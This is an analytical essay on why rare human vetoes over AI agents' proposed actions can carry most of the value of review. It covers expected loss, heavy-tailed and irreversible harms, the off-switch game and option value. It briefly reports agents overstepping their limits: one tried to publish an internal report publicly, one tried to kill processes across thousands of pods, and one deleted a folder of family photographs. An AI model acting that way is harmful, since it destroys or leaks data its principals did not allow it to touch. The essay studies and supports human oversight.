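# Heavy-tailed and irreversible harm, and the value of rare human vetoes over AI proposals

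## What a human veto over AI proposals does

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or moving money. A common safeguard requires a person's approval before an agent's action takes effect. The agent submits each action as a proposal, and the person either approves or refuses (vetoes) it.

Suppose a reviewer approves 97 of every 100 proposals, the rate that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives for permission prompts in its coding agent. The agent would have done almost the same work unattended, but the value of the review may lie in the three refusals. If one of the refused proposals would have wiped a company's customer records, stopping it was worth a year of the reviewer's pay, even though catching it meant also reviewing the 97 that were approved. The approval rate alone doesn't show how much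 the review is worth. That also depends on what the three refused proposals would have done and whether anything worse was among the 97 approved.

### How review works

*Oversight Has a Capacity* describes the usual arrangement as an approval gate, in which software sorts proposed actions by risk, lets the safe ones run, and pauses the risky ones until a person decides. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) splits the pause into steps, in which the system holds the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision, and resumes accordingly.

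Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent lists the directories, finds a large one that looks old, and writes a command to delete it. Before the command runs, a reviewer sees it in a prompt, perhaps with a line of explanation. The directory is deleted only if the reviewer approves; otherwise, the agent tries something else, such as compressing old log files.

In the agent that Snowflake's *Permission modes* documents, a person can reject a call, allow it once, allow that tool for the rest of the session, or always allow it on that machine. The last two options turn off later prompts for that tool. Designers also exempt some actions from human review from the start. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes leaving low-risk, reversible actions to an automated policy and keeping human review for those that are irreversible, novel or high in impact.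 An approval rate therefore covers only the proposals that reach a person, which may be a small part of what the agent does.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give three reasons for human oversight while an agent is operating, rather than before release or after the work is finished: agents can take wrong actions with damaging or irreversible consequences, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might produce, and people who look only at outputs do not reliably catch the errors. These reasons don't show that people are good at such oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues think that current designs make them worse at it.

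There is some agreement that human oversight should be judged by its effect on outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and judges it by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Neither standard counts refusals, so a reviewer could do well by both while vetoing one proposal in a thousand, or fail despite vetoing a third of them.

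### The four outcomes of review

A proposal is good or harmful on balance, and the reviewer approves or vetoes it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposal | The work goes ahead. Cost: the reviewer's time. | False rejection. Cost: the reviewer's time, plus the lost or delayed benefit. |
| Harmful proposal | The harm occurs. Cost: the reviewer's time, plus the whole loss. | The harm does not occur. Cost: the reviewer's time, plus a second attempt by the agent. |

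Psychologists know this grid from signal detection theory, which they developed for tasks like hearing a faint tone in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for errors in AI outputs. In a review of proposals, the "signal" is the harm. *Beyond detection rate* gives the standard names, which are hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection. The last name can confuse readers, because a "correct rejection" means that the observer rightly reports no signal, which for a reviewer means approving a good proposal.

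Langer and colleagues distinguish two factors that determine where a person's decisions fall on the grid. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell errors from sound outputs. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the same evidence. An approval rate of 97 per cent could equally come from a reviewer who detects errors well and receives mostly good proposals, or from one so inclined to approve that the evidence hardly affects the decision.

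The consequences in the four cells are rarely equally serious. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives an example. If the system mistakes an object for a person, the train brakes and may only run late, but if it misses a person on the track, someone may die. Consequences can also differ enormously within one cell, which is easier to overlook. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes an outcome from its payoff for this reason. Letting through a command that overwrites a scratch file and letting through one that publishes the company's source code each count as one miss, but the second does far more harm.

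Anthropic reports cases from its own offices in which a veto prevented harm. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another, late in a long session, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check, rather than a person, blocked both agents, but the cases still show that a veto can prevent far more harm than it causes. Each block caused only a short delay while the agent found a safer route or asked the user. Had the report been published, it might have been impossible to recall.

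A false rejection can be expensive too. If the proposal is an urgent repair to a failing system, the veto does the damage.

### Expected loss

To compare cells with such different contents, one needs a common measure. Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Lynn and colleagues give the example of choosing between cycling and driving to work. The cyclist faces a 50 per cent chance of sun, a 25 per cent chance of light rain, which brings a loss of 10 points of enjoyment, and a 25 per cent chance of heavy rain, which brings a loss of 90. The expected loss from rain is 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 90 = 25 points. Heavy rain accounts for 22.5 of those points, although it is no more likely than light rain. A forecast that warned only of heavy rain would therefore be nearly as useful to the cyclist as one that warned of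 both.

The measure is an average over many occasions. No single ride costs 25 points, and the average can hide which event produces it.

### Heavy tails

Losses are heavy-tailed when extreme values become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution. Suppose one loss in ten is above $1,000. Under an exponential distribution, the share of losses above a given size falls tenfold with each additional $1,000, so only one loss in ten billion is above $10,000. Under a power law, the best-known kind of heavy-tailed distribution, the share falls by a constant factor each time the size is multiplied by ten. If that factor is ten, one loss in a hundred is above $10,000, which is a hundred million times as many as under the exponential distribution.

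When losses are heavy-tailed, a very large total usually comes from one very large event. For example, a householder may pay less for thirty years of repairs to dripping taps and broken windows than for one fire, and can learn little about such a fire from a record of ordinary years. Grocery bills are different, since no single trip to the shop costs more than all the others that year combined.

### Irreversibility

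A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be nearly as bad as the harm itself. In *Irreversibility* (2010), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein complains that the idea is poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in some sense irreversible. He notes that people may mean that a step closes off choices they would want to keep open until they know more, which economists call a loss of option value, or that the thing lost is unique, so nothing else would make up for it.

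Family photographs can't be replaced, so whether their deletion is reversible depends on a backup that the reviewer may not know about. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records a complaint by the investor Nick Davidov, who asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. By his account, the agent deleted a folder containing about fifteen years of family photographs. Futurism quotes a screenshot in which the agent said its script had run a powerful delete command on what it "thought was a separate empty folder". Davidov later reported that Apple's support staff had helped him recover the files through a feature of iCloud, Apple's online storage. Such recovery is not always possible. Apple's *iCloud User Guide* explains how to restore deleted files, but warns that users cannot recover files they have permanently removed.

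Irreversibility is a property of a single loss, whereas a heavy tail describes how the sizes of many losses are spread. Without a backup, the photographs would have been gone for good, but the loss would have affected only one family and would hardly register in a company's accounts. Suppose instead that an agent trading for a firm loses 50 million dollars in an afternoon. An owner with billions can reverse that loss by refilling the account and trade again the next morning. For an owner with only 20 million, the same loss is ruin, meaning a loss after which there are no further rounds in which to recover.

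Measurements of agent behaviour can blur the distinction between the size of a harm and its permanence. For its study of auto mode, Anthropic had a model grade harm from 0 to 10, where 0 was a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, 7 was damage on the level of deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. This scale combines size and permanence, so it has no obvious place for a small but permanent loss, such as that of the photographs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured permanence separately. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), a model classed 0.8 per cent as apparently irreversible. The paper's example is sending an email to a customer, which can't be undone but usually does no harm.

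### A running example

An example with invented numbers makes the argument about rare vetoes easier to follow. An agent makes 100,000 proposals in a year, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Proposals in a year | Loss from each if it takes effect |
|---|---|
| 99,000 | none |
| 990 | 100 dollars |
| 9 | 10,000 dollars |
| 1 | 10 million dollars |

If every proposal took effect, the losses would total 10,189,000 dollars, or about 102 dollars per proposal. These losses are not strictly heavy-tailed, because they have a fixed maximum, but they share the feature that matters here, which is that a very few are far larger than the rest. The large losses may or may not be irreversible, since the 10 million dollars could be a bad trade or a destroyed archive.

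An approval rate of 97 per cent would mean 3,000 vetoes in the year. Only 1,000 proposals are harmful, so at least 2,000 of the vetoes would fall on harmless ones however good the reviewer, and all 3,000 might. The same rate could also come from a reviewer who stops 999 harmful proposals and approves the one that costs 10 million dollars.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule, which is to review every action if the expected harm from leaving one unreviewed exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and to review none if the harm is smaller. The book then adds that errors can spread through later unreviewed actions, so each unreviewed action becomes more dangerous as the share of unreviewed actions grows. Reviewing only some actions can then be the best policy. In one illustration, the harm per action is a third of the review cost, and it is best to review about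 a fifth of actions.

At 102 dollars of expected harm per proposal, even a fairly slow and well-paid reviewer passes the simple test. But the rule sets the expected harm of any reviewed action to zero, which assumes the reviewer catches everything. It also assumes the 102 dollars is known, when in practice someone has to estimate it.

### The positions in dispute

Defenders of the veto give different reasons for it. Some hold that rare vetoes provide most of the value of review because they can prevent the few losses that make up most of the total. Their popular example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to report a missile attack that his warning system had wrongly detected. Others think that irreversibility alone justifies a check. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) supports this view by advising regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown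 size and likelihood to pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The strictest view is that no ordinary benefit can justify even a small chance of ruin.

Some critics of the argument say that estimates of the tail are too weak to guide anyone, since the largest losses have the least data. Others say that refusals give up too much, and here Sunstein supports the critics. In a 2002 essay, he argued that risks lie on all sides of a decision and that universal precaution would forbid every step, including doing nothing. Still others accept that a veto is valuable but think that people shouldn't be the ones to hold it, as Anthropic's decision to replace most permission prompts with an automated check suggests.

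## Why a few rejected proposals can carry most of the value

The claim that rare vetoes provide most of the value of review is based on expected loss. Anyone can check it by adding up what a reviewer saves and costs over a year.

### The value of review

Let Lᵢ be the loss if harmful proposal i takes effect, Bⱼ the benefit if good proposal j takes effect, and v the chance that the reviewer vetoes the proposal in question. Without review, everything takes effect and the year yields ΣBⱼ − ΣLᵢ. With review, each proposal takes effect only with chance 1 − v, and each of the N reviews costs c, so the year yields Σ(1 − vⱼ)Bⱼ − Σ(1 − vᵢ)Lᵢ − Nc. Subtracting the first result from the second leaves

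value of review = ΣvᵢLᵢ − ΣvⱼBⱼ − Nc

The net value of review is the loss that correct vetoes prevent, minus the benefit lost to false rejections, minus the cost of reviewing. The number of vetoes doesn't appear in this formula, so a single veto can account for nearly all of the prevented loss. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a veto prevents the harm, although an agent may cause the same harm by another route. It also assumes that a false rejection loses the whole benefit, although the agent often finds another way to do the work.

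In the running example, the worst of the 1,000 harmful proposals accounts for about 98 per cent of the total loss of 10.189 million dollars. Suppose also that each good proposal is worth 200 dollars. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) calculates the cost of a review by multiplying the time it takes by the reviewer's labour cost and an overhead factor. At 60 dollars an hour and an overhead factor of 1.5, a one-minute review costs 1.50 dollars, which comes to 150,000 dollars for the year.

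Two hypothetical reviewers, Anna and Ben, each wrongly veto 2,000 good proposals. Anna catches 95 per cent of the 999 smaller harms but approves the worst proposal because it looks routine to her. Ben catches 10 per cent of the smaller harms but has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the worst.

| Dollars in a year | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss removed | 179,550 | 8,018,900 |
| Benefit lost to false rejections | 400,000 | 400,000 |
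| Cost of reviewing | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Value of review | −370,450 | 7,468,900 |

Anna removes under 2 per cent of the loss, and the company would have done better with no review. Ben removes about 79 per cent on average. He removes over 98 per cent in four years out of five, but only 0.2 per cent in the fifth. Their approval rates are 97 and 98 per cent, so a manager who looked only at these rates would see almost no difference between them.

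A reviewer much worse than Ben could still be worth paying. One who caught none of the 999 smaller harms and made the same 2,000 false rejections would cover the costs if they had a 5.5 per cent chance of stopping the worst proposal.

### Counting harms and weighing them

The ordinary catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that a reviewer vetoes. It gives a 100-dollar loss and a 10-million-dollar loss the same weight. The severity-weighted catch rate is the share of the expected loss that the vetoes remove:

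severity-weighted catch rate = ΣvᵢLᵢ / ΣLᵢ

Anna scores 95 per cent on the first measure and 1.8 per cent on the second, while Ben scores 10 per cent and 79 per cent. The two measures give the same score if all losses are equal, or if the chance of a veto does not depend on the size of the loss.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows, in an experiment without human reviewers, how such measures can disagree about the same reviews. The experiment used 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and assumed that a reviewer had time to check 144. One queue ranked the answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The other ranked them by the estimated chance of error multiplied by its severity and by how easily someone could correct it. Both queues left about 60 per cent of the wrong answers unreviewed, the lowest share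 possible with 144 checks. After repairs, 88 per cent of the wrong answers remained under the first queue and 72 per cent under the second. But the second queue did worse when errors were weighted by severity, because it favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct but rated least severe in the benchmark.

A reviewer can refuse a proposal without knowing how to repair it, so ease of correction matters much less for a veto. The remaining factors are the chance of harm, its severity and the effort of checking. Severity ratings in the experiment range only from 1 to 3, but losses in the running example range from $100 to $10 million, so severity there can easily outweigh the other factors.

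The same accounting gives a rule for a single proposal. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives it for people who check fields that software has read from documents. Review lowers expected loss only if it cuts the chance of an error by more than c/L, the cost of the review divided by the loss from the error. If a review costs 1.50 dollars, it must cut the chance of error by more than 1.5 percentage points when the possible loss is 100 dollars, but only by more than about one in seven million when the possible loss is 10 million dollars. For very large losses, almost any reduction in the chance of error justifies the cost of review. The rule has no separate term for false rejections, though the paper notes that real reviewers may introduce errors.

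### How much of the loss sits in the tail

The running example contains one enormous loss because its numbers were invented that way. A power law offers a less arbitrary way to ask how much of the total sits in the worst few cases. Suppose that harmful proposals have some minimum loss m, and that the chance of a loss greater than x is

P(L > x) = (m/x)^α

where α is the tail index. As x grows, the number of losses above it falls as x^(−α). Their average size rises in proportion to x, so their share of the total falls only as x^(1−α). The largest fraction q of losses are those above m·q^(−1/α), and putting that value in for x gives

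share of the total held by the largest fraction q = q^(1 − 1/α)

The formula requires α above 1, because at 1 or below the expected loss is infinite, which raises separate disputes. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the same result for wealth, but its exponent is α + 1 because it describes the distribution's density rather than its tail. The paper's estimate for the United States corresponds to an α of 1.1, at which the richest fifth would hold about 86 per cent of all wealth.

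For an exponential distribution with no minimum, the corresponding share is q(1 + ln(1/q)).

| Share of total loss held by | worst 10% | worst 1% | worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| Exponential | 33% | 5.6% | 0.8% |

The worst tenth of cases causes about the same share of total harm under a power law with α = 2 as under an exponential distribution. The difference shows only among even rarer, worse cases, where a company has the fewest records.

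These shares are large, but far below that in the running example, where one loss in 1,000 makes up 98 per cent of the total. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* also gives a formula for the expected size of the largest of n losses. For 1,000 harmful proposals, the expected largest loss is about 51 per cent of the expected total at α = 1.1, 9 per cent at 1.5 and 3 per cent at 2.

A heavy tail alone doesn't make Ben a better reviewer than Anna. If Anna still misses only the worst proposal, she removes about 47 per cent of the expected loss at α = 1.1 and Ben removes about 46. At α = 1.5, she removes 87 per cent and he removes 16. Ben regains his advantage at α = 1.1 if he has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each of the worst 1 per cent of harmful proposals and Anna approves all of them. He then removes 56 per cent of the expected loss and she removes 32. Under the same assumptions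 at α = 1.5, Anna still removes about three times as much as Ben.

A few vetoes provide most of the value only if the distribution of harm has a tail index near 1 or is even more lopsided, as in the running example. With a milder tail, the worst cases still deserve attention far out of proportion to their number, but a reviewer can't ignore the rest.

### The single big jump

With heavy tails, a very bad year is also more likely to come from one large loss than from several moderate ones. Suppose two independent losses add up to 100. If both follow a power law with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.5, a split of 99 and 1 is about 3,200 times as likely as a split of 50 and 50. If both are exponential, every split is equally likely, and if both follow a bell curve, the even split is the most likely. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) draws the same contrast between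 one dominant term and two equal ones.

Mathematicians call the lopsided pattern the principle of the single big jump. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, state it for N independent losses. When X is large,

P(L₁ + … + L_N > X) ≈ P(the largest loss > X)

If p is the chance that a single loss is disastrous, meaning that it exceeds X, then the chance that none of the N losses is disastrous is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to Np when p is small. A reviewer who halves p roughly halves the chance of a disastrous year, even if every small mistake gets through.

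The principle doesn't depend on an exact power law. It holds for the wider class of subexponential distributions, which includes the lognormal. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) argues that membership of this class is what matters here, regardless of the long debate over which curve best fits heavy-tailed data. Defenders of the veto can therefore use this part of the argument without settling the exact shape of the tail.

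The principle describes only unusually large totals, and an ordinary year may still consist of many modest losses. The simple version also assumes that losses are independent. An agent that repeats one mistaken command on 500 machines produces 500 middling losses with a single cause, and a reviewer who sees each command separately may never see a large one. Vezzani and Barkai's paper extends the principle to some correlated processes in physics, but it doesn't cover agents that repeat their own mistakes.

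### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reached much the same accounting from the agent's side in *The Off-Switch Game*. They asked when a robot that aims to serve a person has reason to let that person switch it off. The robot can act at once, which is worth U to the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person lets it proceed with probability π(U). The person knows U, while the robot knows only how likely each value is.

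Acting is worth E[U] on average, where E stands for the expected value, and waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. If acting is good on average, it is the best alternative to waiting, so the gain from waiting is

E[π(U)U] − E[U] = E[−U(1 − π(U))]

The factor 1 − π(U) is the chance of a veto. A veto avoids a loss of −U when U is negative and gives up a benefit of U when U is positive. The formula gives the value of reviewing one proposal, leaving out the resources that review uses.

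In the running example, acting without asking brings an average net gain of about 96 dollars per proposal. Waiting for a person who never errs adds about 102 dollars, and 100 of those dollars come from one proposal in 100,000. Waiting for Ben adds about 76 dollars. Waiting for Anna loses about two dollars, so the robot should act without asking her.

When the left tail of U is heavy, rare bad actions dominate the gain in the same way. If harms follow a power law with α = 1.1, the worst 1 per cent of harmful actions account for 66 per cent of the gain from a perfect judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a bell curve for the robot's beliefs in their examples, which makes extreme harms so unlikely that they add almost nothing. For that case they proved that the gain equals the variance of U multiplied by a measure of how steeply approval rises with U, minus the loss from vetoes at random.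 That theorem doesn't apply to a power law with a tail index of 2 or below, because its variance is infinite. The general expression still applies if the average is finite.

The more serious difficulty is the paper's model of an imperfect person. It sets the chance of approval at

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a noisier judge. Take β to be 50 dollars. In the running example, this reviewer approves about 97 per cent of proposals and lets through 12 per cent of the 100-dollar harms. But the chance of approving a 10,000-dollar harm is less than one in 10^80, and for the 10-million-dollar proposal it is smaller still. The severity-weighted catch rate is 99.9 per cent.

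The paper describes this person as someone who occasionally errs in "unimportant" situations. That assumes good judgement in the cases the argument for rare vetoes depends on. A real reviewer doesn't see U, and the command that deletes an archive may look like the one that deletes a scratch folder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that people can fail when the stakes are high. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where they say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Their formula for human error doesn't cover that case, because the toddler's mistakes don't become rarer as the danger grows.

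Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the bell curve and this formula for error. They describe the situation with five numbers: the chance that an action is good, the average value of good actions, the average value of bad ones, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each of the two cases. Write p₊ and p₋ for the chances that the action is good or bad, e₊ and e₋ for the average values, and r₊ and r₋ for the chances of a correct decision. Following their proof (the theorem as printed has r₋ where the proof has 1 − r₋), waiting is worth

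p₊r₊e₊ + p₋(1 − r₋)e₋

Waiting is therefore better than acting when the harm that correct vetoes prevent, r₋p₋|e₋|, exceeds the benefit that false rejections lose, (1 − r₊)p₊e₊.

This is much more general than the bell curve, but Wängberg and colleagues are wrong to treat the five numbers as always sufficient. The formula multiplies the chance of a correct veto by the average harm, which is valid only if the person is as likely to catch a large harm as a small one. With Anna's catch rate of 95 per cent, the formula gives a gain of about 93 dollars per proposal, but the true figure is a loss of two dollars. For Ben it gives a gain of six dollars, when the true gain is 76. Using the severity-weighted catch rate for r₋ corrects both results. Good proposals need the same treatment if their benefits vary widely.

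*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), a later model, makes the game repeated and adds a cost for oversight. At each step, an agent chooses whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. In one simulation, a pretrained agent's usual route across a grid crosses lava. The simulated overseer doesn't know where the agent is going and, when it steps in, picks at random among moves that avoid the lava. The two still learned to cooperate, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava. This supports the case for rare vetoes, since it shows that a veto can be useful even when its holder couldn't do the task. But this overseer could always tell which moves led into lava.

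### Why counting information misses the value

One could try to measure a reviewer's contribution by the information in the decisions. The usual unit is the bit, which is the information in the toss of a fair coin. Picking one of eight equally likely options carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A veto that a reviewer uses once in 1,000 times carries, on average,

−0.001 × log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 × log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits

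per decision, because the answer is nearly always the same. An employee who picks one of eight colour schemes for a presentation supplies about 260 times as much information as the reviewer does with one decision. Four such picks carry more than a thousand reviews.

This count depends only on how probable each decision was, so the reviewer's contribution comes out as very small whether the one veto saved ten dollars or ten million.

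A similar gap appears in attempts to measure how strongly an agent steers events. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ranks all possible outcomes from best to worst and calculates the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved. The smaller the fraction, the more bits the agent scores. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores two bits, since a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good. Only the order counts, so the score is the same whether the third-best outcome is slightly worse than the second or ruinous. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that this score reflects how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is.

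Adding the sizes of gains and losses back into a measure of optimisation has proved difficult. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring the value of every outcome relative to the worst possible one. But adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability can then push every score towards zero, because nearly all of the value now comes from avoiding an event that was never going to happen. The post ends without a measure that its writers find satisfactory.

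A small change in behaviour can come with a large change in expected loss, and information theory can show this. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another whose divergence from it is arbitrarily small and whose average is arbitrarily large. The proof moves a little probability far out into the tail. Giving a value of t a probability of about c/t adds roughly c to the average however large t is, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. This can't happen with a light tail, because a small divergence then allows only a small change in the average.

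Kwa and colleagues studied rewards in the training of language models, but the theorem applies equally to losses. If losses are heavy-tailed, two agents can behave almost identically by this measure while one has a far higher expected loss. In the running example, removing the worst proposal changes the distribution of outcomes by only about 0.000014 bits but cuts the loss by 98 per cent.

### Vetoes have to fall on the harmful proposals

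A veto is not valuable just because it is rare. Suppose that a reviewer refuses 1 per cent of proposals at random. Each harmful proposal, including the worst, then has a 1 per cent chance of being refused, so the vetoes remove 1 per cent of the expected loss, however heavy the tail. In the running example, they avoid about 102,000 dollars of expected loss but also forgo 1 per cent of the benefits, or 198,000 dollars, before counting the cost of the reviews. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about the robot, which never gains by waiting for a person whose decisions are unrelated to U.

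The argument therefore works only if reviewers are more likely to veto the most harmful proposals than good ones, though the difference needn't be large. The reviewer who breaks even with a 5.5 per cent chance of stopping the worst proposal also refuses about 2 per cent of good ones, so breaking even requires being just under three times as likely to refuse the worst proposal as a good one. We need experiments to find out whether people can do even that with rare dangers, because success with common errors doesn't show that they can. Anna, for example, is 47 times as likely to refuse a proposal that does a small harm as a good one, but she approves the one that costs 10 million dollars.

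## Irreversible harm and the value of checking first

The case for rare vetoes is strongest when a few harms are much larger than the rest. A second argument for review applies even when every harm is modest. If nobody can undo an action, and someone could learn more about it before it takes effect, pausing can be worthwhile even if the action looks good on average.

The argument for checking first comes from environmental economics. As Sunstein recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considered a choice between keeping a virgin redwood forest for recreation and opening it to logging. If the authorities keep the forest and learn that it was worth little, they can still log it, but if they log it and learn that it was worth more standing, they can't restore it. Waiting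 therefore has a value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) reached a similar result for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a large folder. With probability 0.9, the folder holds only scratch files, and deleting it saves 10 dollars in storage. With probability 0.1, it holds the only copy of some survey data, and deleting it does 80 dollars of harm. Acting at once is worth, on average,

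0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1 dollar

A manager who looked only at this average would let the agent go ahead. But suppose that opening the folder first takes a dollar of somebody's time and reveals which case holds. The agent then deletes the folder only if the files are scratch, and the plan is worth

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 dollars

Now add a backup, from which someone can restore the survey data for a total cost of 2 dollars. Deleting first is then worth

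0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 dollars

Checking would still reveal the same fact with the same effort, but it is no longer worthwhile because deleting the folder and waiting for a complaint is now an easier way to find out what was in it.

The two plans are equally good when restoring the data costs 10 dollars. More generally, a check that settles the question pays if

chance of harm × cost of undoing it > cost of the check

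When nobody can undo the harm, the harm itself replaces the cost of undoing it. A heavy tail isn't necessary, since the worst outcome in the example is only eight times as large as the ordinary gain.

Most checks are less conclusive than this one. If the reviewer vetoes the bad deletion with chance r and the good one with chance f, review is worth 8r − 9f dollars after its cost. With a reviewer who catches half of the bad deletions and refuses 5 per cent of the good ones, that is 3.55 dollars, compared with 1 dollar for acting at once. With a reviewer who approves everything unread, it is zero, which is worse than having no review.

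So the gain depends on somebody learning something during the pause. Sunstein quotes three conditions from Fisher's later work under which the reversible choice deserves extra weight: future costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty may shrink with time, and at least one choice is irreversible. In the forest example, information arrives as the years pass. But a reviewer learns nothing just from leaving an approval prompt on a screen for an hour. The reviewer has to open the folder, or already know something the agent doesn't, such as whose data it holds.

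### Two option values

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's measure is now known as quasi-option value. The other comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who in the 1990s compared the chance to make an investment with a financial option. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the difference. In words, his definitions are

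quasi-option value = value of waiting and learning − value of waiting without learning

Dixit–Pindyck option value = better of acting now and waiting to learn − better of acting now and never acting

The folder example shows when they differ. In this version, the check is free, and delay may shrink both the gain and the harm, perhaps because the server is about to close anyway.

| Dollars | Delay costs nothing | Delay halves the payoffs | Delay cuts the payoffs to a tenth |
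|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait and learn | 9 | 4.50 | 0.90 |
| Wait without learning | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Quasi-option value | 8 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Dixit–Pindyck option value | 8 | 3.50 | 0 |

When delay cuts the payoffs to a tenth, waiting still brings 80 cents' worth of information, but the agent should act now because the delay loses more than the information is worth. Quasi-option value can never be negative, since being able to learn leaves nobody worse off. So "we might learn something" is true of almost any pause and can't settle whether to pause.

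Traeger gives a decision rule for each measure. With the Dixit–Pindyck value, the decision maker should wait whenever it is above zero. With quasi-option value, the decision maker should add it to the simple option value, which is Traeger's term for the value of being able to act later even without learning anything, and act now only if the net benefit of acting now is larger than the sum. In the last column of the table, the sum is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90 dollars, which is less than the 1 dollar from acting now.

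Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two values were formally equivalent. However, his proof compares the patient investor with one who expects to learn nothing but may still invest later, while Dixit and Pindyck compare the patient investor with one who must invest now or never. Mensink and Requate pointed out the discrepancy in 2005, and Traeger's paper extends their result.

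*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility can fail to favour caution when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. This exception matters mainly for choices of degree, such as how much to invest this year. The original result, that irreversibility favours caution, is more reliable for all-or-nothing choices, such as a reviewer's decision to approve or refuse a single deletion.

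The argument for checking first applies even to someone who cares only about the average result. In the folder example, spending a dollar to open the folder raises the average from 1 dollar to 8. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification, goes further. It includes a principle that a model facing potentially irreversible consequences should accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance, because people can usually return to a missed opportunity but can't correct a catastrophe. This preference for safety goes beyond option value and needs its own defence.

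### What counts as irreversible

Sunstein advises regulators to buy an option to prevent an irreversible harm later, though they may never use it if the danger turns out to be slight. He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. His example is the judge Richard Posner's argument that modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions buy an option to slow global warming later at a lower cost. For an agent's proposals, keeping the option to prevent harm takes the reviewer's time and causes delay.

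Sunstein says that how much to pay depends on the details, and his principle gives no formula. His objection that any loss is in some sense irreversible also applies to his own principle. A government can remove a highway, for instance, but it can't recover the years when the land could have been used for something else. Nor is permanence alone a reason for special care, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but doesn't call for a precautionary principle.

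Sunstein's two meanings of irreversibility have different consequences. Lost flexibility justifies paying some premium to avoid it, for the reasons economists give. The loss of something unique, such as a species or a wild river, shouldn't be treated as just another cost, but its uniqueness doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing it. Sunstein says such things are not infinitely valuable, and even to protect their children, people take some precautions and decline others.

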